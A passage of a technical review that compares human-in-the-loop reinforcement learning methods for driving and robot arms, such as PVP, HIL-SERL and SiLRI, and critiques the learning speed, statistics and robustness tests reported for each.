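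The two modes may still differ, however. The reward without help was better under continuous guidance, with a p-value of 0.064, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. With only ten drivers, a real difference of this size could easily miss the cut-off. The drivers also did the continuous sessions second, after an extra half-hour of practice, which may have helped that mode. Nobody compared the two modes on new roads.

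Human workload remained a problem after Hug-DRL. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), which deals with real-world driving, lists the demands of continuous oversight among the obstacles to wider use. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a different remedy for robots, in which a program makes most of the interventions. The program predicts how the value of the situation is changing, and when the recent trend looks bad enough, it replaces the policy's action with a short recovery sequence. A person handles the cases that the program fails to resolve. With such a system, the choice between continuous and intermittent guidance depends partly on how much one trusts the program.

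### Did the driver's skill matter?

Ten new people, five with a driving licence and five without, trained Hug-DRL cars without first practising on the simulator. The average training reward was −0.48 with these drivers and −0.21 with the practised ones. Wu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.11 and conclude that the method has no particular skill requirements.

That conclusion looks too strong. The reported standard deviations are 0.17 and 0.14. If they describe variation among ten people per group, an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.001, so the practised drivers probably got better results. Wu and colleagues also found no significant difference between people with and without a licence, but a comparison with five people per group could detect only a very large effect.

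These comparisons are relevant to robustness to human error, but they measure reward during training, not the performance of the finished policies. The driver earns part of that reward directly by driving well.

### Hug-DRL on five unseen scenarios

For the tests outside the training scenario, Wu and colleagues changed the traffic in five ways:

- an empty road
- an urban lane change, with vehicles and pedestrians in new positions and smaller speed differences
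- an urban lane-keeping task
- a highway with three different relative speeds and no pedestrians
- a road with motorcycles, a bus and pedestrians with different characteristics

The trained policies drove without human help from various starting positions, so these tests measure robustness to changed conditions and to the human's absence, but not to disturbances. Wu and colleagues also tested behaviour cloning and DAgger, whose average episode lengths are not comparable.

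| Method | Average episode length in training, steps | Success in unseen scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Hug-DRL | 93.1 | 100% |
| IA-RL | 83.2 | 65.3% |
| HI-RL | 75.8 | 76.9% |
| TD3, no driver | 44.3 | 84.6% |
| DAgger | | 84.6% |
| Behaviour cloning | | 73.1% |

IA-RL and HI-RL kept the car on the road much longer than TD3 during training but did worse than TD3 on the new scenarios. Anyone choosing a method by its training curve would have picked either of them over TD3. Wu and colleagues suggest that bad human actions distorted the data from which these two methods learned. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the design of Hug-DRL, which ignores actions that the critic rates poorly, but nobody tested it. The penalties for interventions could also have contributed.

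The sample is probably small too. The percentages fit 26 test drives per method, with 22 successes for TD3, 20 for HI-RL and 17 for IA-RL. If there were 26, even a gap as large as Hug-DRL's lead over TD3 would arise by chance about 11% of the time between equally good methods. The reversal is a good reason not to rely on training performance, but it is weak evidence for ranking these methods.

### PVP: learning from takeovers without a reward

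A hand-written reward can miss things that a driver cares about, and the learner may exploit it. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, therefore dropped the reward and used takeovers as the only source of guidance. In their method, PVP, the driver presses a button to take control. While the driver steers, the system records both the driver's action, a_h, and the action the policy would have taken in the same state, a_n.

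PVP trains the critic to give the driver's action a value of +1 and the overridden action a value of −1:

$$J_{\text{label}} = [Q(s,a_h) - 1]^2 + [Q(s,a_n) + 1]^2.$$

Most of the training data have no labels, because the driver wasn't intervening. PVP gives these steps values through the usual critic update, with the reward removed:

$$J_{\text{spread}} = \big[Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]^2.$$

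If the driver has shown a good action in some state, and that action has a value of 1, then with γ = 0.99 the action that led to that state gets a value of 0.99. The action ten steps before the labelled one gets about 0.90, and the action 100 steps before it gets about 0.37. The policy is trained to choose high-value actions, so it learns to imitate the driver and to steer towards states where it can predict what the driver would do. Since the update uses the value of the best available next action, the −1 labels should spread much less than the +1 labels. They mainly discourage the particular action that the driver overrode.

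Peng and colleagues tried giving the learner a reward of +1 for every step the human controlled, but the policy learned nothing useful. It could collect the reward by driving badly enough that the human always took over. A matching reward of −1 for the overridden action wouldn't work either, because the car never carried out that action and the state that would have followed is unknown.

PVP draws half of each batch from human data, for the same reason HIL-SERL does. It also removes exploration noise from the policy's actions, because drivers found a jittery car exhausting to supervise. A version with random actions succeeded in 20% of tests in the CARLA driving simulator, compared with 73% for the normal version.

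### Crashes, human data and held-out roads

Peng and colleagues recruited five students with driving licences. The main experiment used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates road layouts automatically, with 50 scenes for training and 50 others for testing without the driver's help. The table includes SAC, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, and two earlier methods that learn from takeovers, IWR and HACO. IWR copies the driver and gives extra weight to interventions, and HACO also learns values without a reward.

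| Method | Training steps | Of which human | Crashes in training | Success on held-out roads | Crashes per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,740 | 70% | 0.47 |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2,760 | 82% | 0.73 |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 56 | 4.5% | 1.98 |
| IWR | 45,000 | 35,800 | 52 | 46.5% | 1.46 |
| HACO | 40,000 | 19,200 | 130 | 13.9% | 1.65 |
| PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 85.7% | 0.90 |

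PVP matched or beat the reward-based algorithms with 4% of the environment steps. A comparable run with a gamepad took about an hour. PVP also needed less human data than the other takeover methods and succeeded far more often.

PVP had 77 crashes during training and TD3 had 1,740, mostly because PVP trained for far fewer steps. Per thousand steps, PVP crashed 1.9 times and TD3 1.7 times. At the start of training, TD3 probably crashed more often than its average, so the driver may well have made PVP's early steps safer. For a company that wants one trained policy, the total number of crashes is what counts, and PVP had far fewer.

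On the held-out roads, PVP reached the destination more often than TD3 but crashed almost twice as often per episode. An episode can include a crash and still count as a success. TD3 was more robust by crash rate, which would matter more than success rate for a real car.

The held-out roads test how well the policy drives in new scenes without a human, but the scenes are only fairly mildly different because the same generator produced both the training and test sets. Peng and colleagues also used the test roads to pick the best saved policy from each run, so every method's reported results are somewhat better than they would be on fresh roads. In CARLA, the training and test roads were the same, so PVP's 73% success there measures final performance, not robustness to new conditions.

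Test success also varied with the driver's controls, at 92.0% with a gamepad, 85.7% with a keyboard and 80.8% with a steering wheel. The gamepad run needed 7,400 human steps, about half as many as the keyboard run.

### Missed takeovers and bad corrections

Peng and colleagues also derive a limit on how often the car acts against the driver's wishes during training. Let m be the rate of steps on which the policy does something unwanted and the driver fails to step in. Let e be the driver's own error rate, and f the intervention ratio. The discounted total of unwanted actions is then at most

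$$\frac{m + e f}{1 - \gamma}.$$

For a driver who misses 1% of steps in this way, controls the car for 37% of steps (f = 0.37) and makes mistakes in 2% of those, the limit with γ = 0.99 is (0.01 + 0.0074) / 0.01 = 1.74. As the policy improves, f falls and the driver's mistakes at the wheel add less to the limit, but missed takeovers still count in full. Towards the end of training, the driver's attention therefore matters more than driving skill.

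The formula covers safety during training but not how mistakes affect the finished policy. PVP assumes that the human action is always good, so a bad correction gets the same +1 as a good one. Hug-DRL has a reward it can use to tell them apart. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that poor human driving damages learning, but they did not test PVP with deliberately bad drivers.

Later work has tried to learn more from each takeover. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), the driver uses a forecast of the car's path to decide whether to take over. When the driver corrects an action, the system forecasts where the policy's action would have led and marks the driver's action as the better one in each of those future states too. The forecast can't extend very far, since a swerve that is correct now may be wrong two seconds later. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*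 (2025) applies a distributional version of PVP to driving.

### PVP4Real: fifteen minutes on two robots

All the PVP experiments used simulators. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, moved the method to a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged Unitree Go2. Their version, PVP4Real, adds a behaviour-cloning term to the policy's loss, so the policy is trained to copy the driver directly as well as to choose actions with high values.

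Each robot trained for 2,000 environment steps at five steps a second, or about seven minutes of human supervision. The whole session took less than 15 minutes. The delivery robot learned to use colour and depth images to travel along a 20-metre corridor while avoiding obstacles and people. Both robots also learned to follow a person around an empty car park at a distance of about four metres.

The team compared PVP4Real with behaviour cloning on a similar amount of human data, and ran 20 trials of each test without human help. These are the most informative results:

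| Test | Seen in training? | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot: person walking around in the corridor | Yes | 45% | 90% |
| Delivery robot: person suddenly steps in front | Yes | 60% | 100% |
| Delivery robot: person it follows suddenly stops | Yes | 45% | 85% |
| Go2: person it follows suddenly stops | Yes | 80% | 100% |
| Go2: person walks off sideways at once | No | 0% | 100% |

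PVP4Real did well when a person suddenly stopped or stepped in front of the robot, but its training included similar disturbances, so these tests don't show how it would handle unfamiliar ones. The sideways walk tests it under changed conditions, since nobody walked that way during training.

Cloning probably failed on the sideways walk because a good human operator rarely lets the person leave the camera's view, whereas PVP4Real's training included takeovers after the robot had lost sight of the person. The policy can also use the last five observations, which cover one second, to infer which way the person went.

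Fifteen minutes is impressive for a robot learning from camera images. But cloning is an easy method to beat, and the real-robot tests included no other takeover method and no method that learns from a reward. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of about 14%. A broader comparison in simulation used eight training runs per method, but a trained program replaced the human driver.

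### iDDQN: does it learn faster and generalise better?

Sygkounas, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2025) claim in *Interactive Double Deep Q-network* that their system, iDDQN, converges faster and generalises better. It learns to steer a car with no brakes at 32 to 40 km/h in AirSim, a realistic driving simulator. An episode counts as a success once the total reward passes 1,000, and a crash ends it early. The settings list one human intervention every 20,000 steps, with a limit of five.

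When the driver intervenes, iDDQN mixes the Q-values of two actions:

$$Q_{\text{mix}} = h\,Q(s, a_{\text{human}}) + (1-h)\,Q(s, a_{\text{learner}}),$$

and moves the mixture towards the critic's usual target. The human weight h can stay fixed or fall from 1 to 0 over 80,000 steps. (Read literally, the formula also shrinks the estimate on steps without an intervention, which would upset the learning, so the weight presumably applies only during interventions.)

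The mixing misassigns credit, because the reward and the next state both follow from the human's action. If the learner's action would have hit a tree and the driver steered around it, the good outcome is due entirely to the driver, but with h = 0.5 the update credits half of it to the learner's action. Sygkounas and colleagues attribute the poor results at h = 0.5 to conflict between human and learner, and this misplaced credit may be much of the reason.

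The car trained in a residential area and then drove 100 episodes in a coastal area not used in training. DQfD, in the table, is an earlier method that trains on demonstrations before learning from reward.

| Method | Average reward, residential | Average reward, coastal | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| iDDQN, h falling from 1 to 0 | 859 | 235 | 27% |
| iDDQN, h = 1 | 812 | 157 | 19% |
| iDDQN, h = 0.5 | 695 | 82 | 12% |
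| No human input, h = 0 | 762 | 78 | 10% |
| DQfD | 784 | 139 | 18% |
| HG-DAgger | 110 | 36 | 33% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68 | 19 | 28% |

The falling weight gave the best results in both places, and its coastal reward was three times that of the learner without human input. This supports a claim that it generalises better than the other methods. But every policy did badly on the coast, where the best average was less than a quarter of the way to the success mark. The reported spread for that policy is only 3.4 points. If this describes variation between episodes, none of the 100 episodes can have succeeded. The car probably crashed at nearly the same spot every time, in which case the 100 episodes provide little more evidence than one would.

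The evidence for faster convergence is weaker. Sygkounas and colleagues don't report how many steps each method needed to reach a given reward, and iDDQN leads its competitors mainly late in training, which is evidence of better final performance. HG-DAgger stopped after 21,000 steps, while the human weight in iDDQN took 80,000 steps to reach zero. The runs with human interventions also used only two random seeds, and the training rewards vary by more than 100 points around their averages, so the gap between 859 and 762 could be partly due to chance.

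The comparison of intervention frequencies is more informative about convergence speed. With h = 1, doubling the frequency improved early performance, but not in proportion to the extra human work. Continuous guidance similarly led early in the Hug-DRL experiments.

iDDQN also comes with a module that estimates what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened. It agreed with the driver in 94.2% of cases, a much kinder verdict on human corrections than the Q-OIL study gave. But the module looks only four steps ahead, and its reward predictions are off by 0.06 per step on average. In the published example, the human's total reward was 2.22 and the predicted total for the learner was 2.04. Four average errors in the same direction would be enough to close that gap.

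### What the learner can discover after the driver stops

Suppose a driver always passes a parked van on the left, but a path on the right is equally safe and a few steps shorter. If the reward includes a small penalty for each step, a learner like Hug-DRL can find the shorter path after the driver stops intervening. Its exploration noise may eventually take it to the right, where the critic will estimate a higher return. The policy can then shift to that path because the weight on imitating the driver fades.

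PVP has no such signal. The driver's action on the left is labeled 1. If the path on the right takes eight steps to rejoin a state in which the driver has shown what to do, the first action on that path is worth about 0.99⁸, or 0.92, so the learner keeps to the left even though the right is shorter. It would also rarely try the right, because its actions contain no noise.

Even without a reward, a learner can get better on its own at recovering from small errors, because as it drives it meets new states and learns which actions lead back to familiar ones. But a crash brings no penalty when no driver is there to override the action that caused it. Further training without the driver could therefore reinforce a bad habit, so it seems safer to freeze the policy when the driver leaves.

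When Peng and colleagues added the simulator's reward to PVP, success on the held-out MetaDrive roads fell from 85.7% to 75.5%, and success in CARLA fell from 73% to 47%. They suspect that the reward conflicted with what the drivers wanted. But those runs were short and a driver was present throughout, so the learner had little left to discover alone.

The iDDQN results suggest the opposite, though only weakly, because they come from two seeds. Letting the human weight fall to zero gave a higher coastal reward than keeping it at 1, perhaps because the learner had more freedom to correct what it had copied. The Hug-DRL fine-tuning test did include a period without the driver, but its 20 episodes were too few to show much discovery, and the average reward fell slightly. A proper comparison would train the same car with and without a reward, remove the driver, and continue for several hundred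 thousand steps before testing both policies on new roads.

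## Human corrections in real-robot reinforcement learning: HIL-SERL

HIL-SERL trains robot arms using human takeovers and a task reward, and a person keeps correcting the arm until it no longer needs help. Luo and colleagues (*Science Robotics*, 2025) report that after a few hours of training, the arms succeeded in every test trial and recovered when someone interfered with the task. By their account, speed and robustness improve together. The evidence for speed is good, but the evidence for recovery consists of filmed examples without scores, and three of the five successors covered below did not test recovery from disturbances.

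### The training loop

One task is to press a memory card into its slot on a computer motherboard. Too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it sticking out. Before training, an operator steers the arm with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in three dimensions, and collects about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else. This takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on the camera images from these examples supplies the reward, 1 when it recognises a finished insertion and 0 otherwise. It was 97% accurate for the memory card. The operator then records 20 demonstrations, which go into the human buffer.

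During training, the policy chooses a movement ten times a second from two wrist-camera images and the gripper's position, speed and contact forces. A separate controller, running a thousand times a second, limits how hard the arm can press, so random exploration is less likely to break anything. When the arm gets stuck or heads into a state it can't escape, the operator takes over, corrects it and returns control to the policy. Meanwhile, the learner draws half of every batch from each of its two buffers, updates the critic and the policy, and periodically sends the new policy to the arm. Takeovers are long and frequent at first, but become shorter and rarer as the policy improves, until the intervention ratio reaches zero.

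The policy's loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where 𝓗 is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are, and α sets how much that variety counts. Nothing in this loss favours copying the person. The imitation weight is zero, and the policy learns which human actions are good only through the critic.

HI-RL also kept the policy's loss unchanged in the driving experiments, and its cars did badly once the driver left. HIL-SERL probably avoids this because its arms practise for hours, while those cars had ten episodes of correction. The entropy term also keeps the arm trying varied actions, which gives it a better chance of finding a good action far from its current one. But the two systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

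### Why corrections teach recovery

In a clean demonstration, the memory card goes straight into the slot, so the policy sees no examples of a tilted card. Suppose the arm presses too early and the card tilts. If every attempt from there has failed, the critic estimates the value of every action at about zero, and nothing steers the policy towards any of them. The operator then takes over, backs off, realigns the card and completes the insertion 20 steps later. With this task's discount factor of 0.97, backing off has a value of about 0.97²⁰, or 0.54. The policy can now learn to back off, practise the manoeuvre from similar states and improve on it.

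The rescue also makes the original mistake look less serious. Once the arm can recover, pressing too early has a value of 0.97²¹, or 0.53. A careful approach that takes ten steps from the same state has a value of 0.74, so an accurate critic still rates it higher. But early in training, the critic's errors can easily exceed that difference, and the arm may keep making a mistake that someone always fixes. Res-HIL and ReF-HIL, described below, therefore penalize the steps just before a takeover.

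Luo and colleagues tested the value of human corrections on three tasks. In the dashboard task, two arms lift a car part together and fit its pins into several holes. In the flipping task, an arm flips an object in a pan.

| Training | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no human data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Behaviour cloning, 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Reward and a permanent pull towards 200 demonstrations | 8% | 18% | 72% |
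| Reward and 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With ten times the usual number of demonstrations but no corrections, the arm inserted the memory card about half the time and never fitted the dashboard part. This is strong evidence that corrections help in a way that extra demonstrations don't. The flipping result doesn't contradict this, since Luo and colleagues describe intervention in that task as difficult and undesirable.

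However, the comparison doesn't control for the amount of human work. Recording 200 demonstrations at about ten seconds each takes a little over half an hour, plus resets, while someone has to supervise the memory-card session for an hour and a half.

### Training times and success rates

The table compares HIL-SERL with copying methods. For most tasks, the comparison was with HG-DAgger, using the same number of episodes and roughly as many interventions as HIL-SERL. For two tasks it was with behaviour cloning, using 200 demonstrations for flipping and 50 for Jenga whipping, in which the arm flicks a block out of a tower with a whip. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 unaided trials of each task.

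| Task | HIL-SERL training, hours | Success with copying | Seconds per run, copying | Seconds per run, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| USB plug, grasp and insert | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Cable into clip | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 | 77% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 79% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
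| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Handover between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Timing belt | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Jenga whipping | 1.25 | 8% | | |
| Flipping | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Luo and colleagues also chained the three shelf policies to build a whole shelf, allowing two attempts at each stage. HIL-SERL succeeded in all ten trials and HG-DAgger in one.

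HG-DAgger received about the same human data, so most of the gap in success probably comes from learning from reward. The reward also explains the shorter runs. With a discount factor of 0.97 and ten steps a second, inserting the card in 4.8 seconds is worth 0.97⁴⁸, or 0.23, at the start of the run, while taking 8.3 seconds is worth 0.08. The critic therefore values the faster run almost three times as highly, whereas a method that copies the person isn't trained to be faster than they are.

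Luo and colleagues' main reported training time of 1 to 2.5 hours excludes the timing belt task, which took six hours. The memory card task took 32,000 environment steps, or 53 minutes of robot motion, and the timing belt task took 108,000 steps, or three hours. Resets, pauses and computing therefore take up much of the session.

Someone has to supervise the whole session, and in five of the tasks, including the timing belt, a person also put everything back in place between episodes.

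The 100% success rates are good evidence that the trained policies perform well and no longer need a person to intervene. They are weaker evidence of how the policies would handle changed conditions, because the tests stayed close to the training set-up. The memory-card runs started within a range of 4 centimetres and 6 degrees, and the paper lists no variation in the starting position for the handover.

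### The disturbances have no scores

Luo and colleagues deliberately disturbed several of the trained policies. They moved the motherboard while the arm was inserting the memory card, and bent and shifted the timing belt during assembly. In the handover and dashboard tasks they forced the grippers open, and in the USB task they made the arm lose its grip on the plug. The arms followed the moving slot, or grasped the object again and carried on.

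The recoveries are impressive, but Luo and colleagues describe the results as qualitative and present them as image sequences and videos, without the number of attempts or a success rate. The videos could come from a policy that recovers nine times in ten or from one that recovers half the time. Luo and colleagues argue that imitation would usually fail to produce such behaviour, but they don't report how the HG-DAgger policies performed under the same disturbances.

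HIL-SERL credits the arm's own exploration. While practising with the USB plug, for example, the arm can discover that a poor grasp leads to a failed insertion, and that letting go and grasping again is worth the delay. The paper's plots of the memory-card task support this explanation. As training went on, the gripper's positions formed a funnel that narrowed from the starting area down to the slot. Inside the funnel, small changes to an action greatly changed the critic's estimate, so the critic had learned which movements mattered there. Under HG-DAgger, the gripper's positions were more spread out.

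A funnel would explain why the arm can handle a nudge, which usually moves it to another part of the funnel. This robustness would have a limit, since a big enough push would take the arm to states it rarely visited during training.

Some of HIL-SERL's robustness may come from its coordinates rather than from exploration or human corrections. HIL-SERL measures the gripper's position relative to where the episode began, and the policy's movements are relative to the gripper's current position. A motherboard that has moved two centimetres therefore gives the policy much the same input as an unmoved one approached from a different starting point, and training covers many starting points. A copying policy with the same inputs should get some of the same benefit. Without a scored comparison, we can't separate the effects of the coordinates, the exploration and the human corrections.

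Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't randomise conditions extensively or test the policies in unstructured environments. They suggest training for longer with more variation. This would improve robustness but lengthen training, so speed and robustness may stop rising together once the conditions vary enough. HIL-SERL's weaker results in a larger workspace, covered in the next section, also suggest this. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) adds that HIL-SERL and related systems don't explicitly address visual robustness.

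### Res-HIL, ReF-HIL and OHP-RL

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy trained to copy 20 demonstrations. It freezes that policy and trains a second network to add a correction to each of the policy's actions. The second network outputs zero at first, so the arm starts with the frozen policy's abilities. When a person takes over, the network learns the difference between the person's action and the frozen policy's. The method also reduces the reward for the three steps before a takeover, with the largest penalty on the last step.

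After ten minutes of training, Res-HIL succeeded in 50% to 100% of trials on five tasks. On one of them, routing a cable around a post and plugging it in with three cameras, Res-HIL reached 92% after ten minutes and 100% by the end, while HIL-SERL was still at 0% after 45 minutes. HIL-SERL was slow here, but it may have succeeded eventually, since Luo and colleagues gave it between one and six hours per task. Iavorskaia and colleagues also trained every method three times, and success rates differed by at most four percentage points between repetitions, which is unusually good evidence of stability for work on physical robots.

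Another of their tasks shows how learning from reward can go wrong. The arm had to fit a lid into an opening one edge at a time, because pushing it straight through could damage the parts. HIL-SERL succeeded in 84% of runs. In the other 16% it pushed the lid straight through, which counted as a failure. Its successful runs took 2.0 seconds on average, compared with 6.0 for Res-HIL. Fast completion is weak evidence of a good policy if the reward doesn't rule out harmful shortcuts.

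ReF-HIL, from a different team also led by a Luo, trains a network to recognise which actions are close to what a person would do in each state. Training lets the policy seek reward within this "fence" of actions and pushes it back when it strays outside. ReF-HIL also uses successful human runs to set a minimum for the critic's estimates, which stops the critic from undervaluing good human actions early on. It took 18 to 63 minutes to reach 90% success on five tasks, and its final policies succeeded in 91.7% to 100% of trials.

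Res-HIL and ReF-HIL seem to conflict on whether copying helps. On an easy peg-insertion task in Res-HIL, the arm reached 100% success in eight minutes with the copying term, but only 20% after 30 minutes without it. On a cable task in ReF-HIL, success was 45% after about 70 minutes with a penalty for departing from human-like actions inside the fence, compared with 90% without the penalty. Those two results come from one training run each.

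One possible explanation, suggested by the worked example in the section on advice, is that copying helps while the critic is poor but hinders learning later. The peg task was short, and the two ReF-HIL variants diverged only late in training. ReF-HIL also uses its fence and minimum values to guide the policy early on, so it needs a copying penalty less.

*OHP-RL* moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the one it replaced. This update has a high weight in states where the critic's value estimate is higher for the person's action than for the policy's current one. In trials without human help, the final policies pressed a bell 100% of the time (98% for HIL-SERL), pushed a ball to its goal 70% of the time (36%) and moved a sandbag 68% of the time (16%).

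OHP-RL was also tested with less helpful corrections. Normally, the operator moved the arm back to a state near the desired path. In a second version of the sandbag task, the operator only moved it away from danger, which made less progress towards the goal. Success fell from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL, and from 66% to 30% with SiLRI, the system from the lid-closing example. SiLRI's larger drop makes sense because it copies the operator's actions more directly, and actions that only avoid danger are poor ones to copy. The test doesn't show what happens when corrections are wrong rather than just cautious, as people's often are.

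### Replacing most of the human corrections

Liu's system, AutoSERL, uses a program to steer the arm back towards a single demonstration. If the arm makes no progress for 20 steps near the object, the program also generates recovery data by moving the arm back to a safe point and replaying the part of the demonstration that makes contact. After eight minutes of training, AutoSERL succeeded in 50 out of 50 trials without help on both plug and USB insertion. It reached 100% success at least as quickly as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks.

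Those speed tests always used the same starting arrangement, which makes the tasks much easier to learn, so the results are weak evidence of robustness. Liu separately reports strong performance when positions vary. Some human work also remains, because the rewards come from manual labels.

*UniIntervene++* (2026), a successor to UniIntervene, uses a second learner to choose what controls the arm: the policy, a program that steers towards a demonstration, or a program that combines basic movements using estimated object positions. The second learner receives less reward when it uses either program, which encourages it to return control to the policy.

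The helpers may work so well that the policy gets no practice, so UniIntervene++ makes it act alone for short stretches. These stretches lengthen after several good performances and shorten if the arm strays too far or becomes unsafe.

Average success over five tasks was 89.7%, compared with 83.7% for HIL-SERL, and the human intervention rate fell from 54.0% to 0.8%. The drop in intervention is far more convincing than the gain in success, which is small enough that a few lucky training runs could explain it. The intervention rate also excludes the work engineers have to do to prepare the helper programs.

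AutoSERL averaged only 73.7% in the same experiments, mostly because it performed poorly at moving a ring. Liu's finding that AutoSERL matches HIL-SERL may therefore not extend to tasks of this kind.

HIL-SERL's results vary even more between laboratories. It succeeded in 90% of USB insertions in the UniIntervene++ experiments, but in none of the plug insertions in the ReF-HIL experiments. The tasks, training times and operators all differed, and researchers usually know their own system better than the one they compare it with. A low score for HIL-SERL in a successor's paper is therefore weak evidence that the method is poor.

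### How often do these papers measure robustness?

"Unaided trials" in the table are tests of robustness to the human's absence.

| System | Speed measure | Human effort | Robustness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 1 to 6 hours of clock time per task | 20 to 30 demonstrations for most tasks; intervention ratio falls to zero | Unaided trials; disturbances shown but not scored |
| Res-HIL | 50% to 100% success after 10 minutes | 20 demonstrations; lower intervention ratio than HIL-SERL | Unaided trials only |
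| ReF-HIL | 18 to 63 minutes of active training to reach 90% success | 20 demonstrations; intervention ratio shown as curves | Unaided trials only |
| OHP-RL | Learning curves | Intervention ratio shown as curves | Unaided trials; success falls from 68% to 52% with coarser corrections |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% average success on the same interaction budget as its rivals | 0.8% human intervention rate | Unaided stretches during training |
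| AutoSERL | Minutes to reach 100% success | One demonstration, plus manual success labels | Unaided trials; strong performance reported when positions vary |

Every system has a measure of speed, but the measures differ too much to rank the systems by speed. Unaided trials are also common, which is a strength of this work.

Scored tests of the other three kinds of robustness are much rarer. OHP-RL includes one for human error, and Liu reports results for changed positions. HIL-SERL reports no scores for its disturbances, and the Res-HIL, ReF-HIL and OHP-RL experiments included no disturbances. A scored disturbance test with fifty ten-second trials would take less than ten minutes of robot motion, plus resets.

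## Early speed and recovery from disturbances: the SiLRI comparison

The SiLRI experiments are unusual because they measure both learning speed and recovery. Zhao and colleagues trained robot arms with four methods, then moved the objects while the finished policies were running and counted how often the policies recovered. HG-DAgger was ahead for the first ten minutes of training, but its policies seldom recovered. HIL-SERL learned slowly and its policies also seldom recovered, while SiLRI learned quickly and its policies recovered most often. In this comparison, early learning speed did not reliably predict robustness to disturbances.

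### How SiLRI sets the imitation weight

SiLRI (state-wise Lagrangian reinforcement learning from suboptimal interventions) assumes that people are more reliable in some states than in others, and that consistent actions indicate reliability. One task is to pick up a Chinese knot, a soft cord ornament, and hang it on a hook. In 20 demonstrations, the operator picked up the knot almost the same way each time, but varied much more in states that needed precision. SiLRI therefore copies the person closely at the pickup and relies more on the critic near the hook.

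Besides the critic and the policy, SiLRI trains a network to predict what the person would do. It fits the demonstrations and corrections, and outputs an average action β(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for each state. The policy's action π(s) has to stay within a certain distance of the average:

$$\|\pi(s) - \beta(s)\|^2 \le 6\,\sigma(s) + 0.1.$$

The 6 is the number of dimensions in which the arm moves and turns, and Zhao and colleagues added the 0.1 as slack because it helped in practice.

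A fourth network outputs a multiplier λ(s), which works like a fine for breaking the limit. It rises in states where the policy is too far from the person's average action and falls towards zero elsewhere. The policy minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{1+\lambda(s)}\Big[-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\|\pi(s)-\beta(s)\|^2\Big],$$

so the imitation weight is λ/(1 + λ). On the Open Cabinet task, the average multiplier soon rose above 1, because the untrained policy acted nothing like the person, and later settled around 0.3. The imitation weight therefore fell from more than a half to about 23%. This is the kind of decline that the worked example in the section on advice supports, and nobody had to choose a schedule for it.

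Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that the standard way of training learned multipliers causes severe oscillations, partly because an overshoot in one state spreads to neighbouring states. To limit this problem, SiLRI trains its multiplier network at a hundredth of the learning rate of its other networks. The network that predicts the person's actions gets only 50 updates for every 50 new human steps. With more updates on so little data, its standard deviation could shrink to almost zero, which would tighten the limit everywhere.

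### A consistent and an inconsistent state

As an invented example, suppose the critic's highest-rated action is 0.8 away from the person's average action, on a scale where each dimension runs from −1 to 1. Suppose also that the critic's rating of other actions falls with their squared distance from its highest-rated one. The action that minimises the loss is then 0.8/(1 + λ) away from the person's average. If this distance exceeds the limit, λ rises until the policy is exactly at the limit.

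| | Consistent state | Inconsistent state |
|---|---|---|
| Person's standard deviation, σ | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Largest squared distance allowed, 6σ + 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.90 |
| Squared distance of the critic's favourite | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Multiplier settles at | 0.71 | 0 |
| Imitation weight | 0.41 | 0 |
| Policy's distance from the person's average | 0.47 | 0.80 |

The policy moves a little over halfway to the critic's highest-valued action in the consistent state and all the way there in the inconsistent state.

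Zhao and colleagues justify the limit with a bound on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In that derivation, the allowed distance is proportional to σ, so the policy could stray 15 times as far in the inconsistent state as in the consistent one. The rule they train with compares the squared distance with σ rather than σ² and adds the slack, so the policy can stray only about 2.9 times as far.

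Consistency is also an imperfect sign of skill. The timid adviser in the earlier worked example was perfectly consistent, always choosing 0.6 when the best action was 1.0. The slack of 0.1 would let the policy reach about 0.92, but a larger consistent mistake would keep it further from the best action. A person can also be inconsistent without being wrong, for example by passing an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right when both routes work.

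Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) object in *BEE* that SiLRI sets a single limit for the whole action. In their phone-charging task, the spread of human corrections varied about threefold across the arm's seven joints. BEE therefore sets a separate limit for each dimension of the action. Using a single limit per state instead gave the same success rate on phone charging, where the starting policy already succeeded in 90% of trials, but did far worse on hanging up a snack packet, where the starting policy always failed.

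### Learning speed on eight tasks

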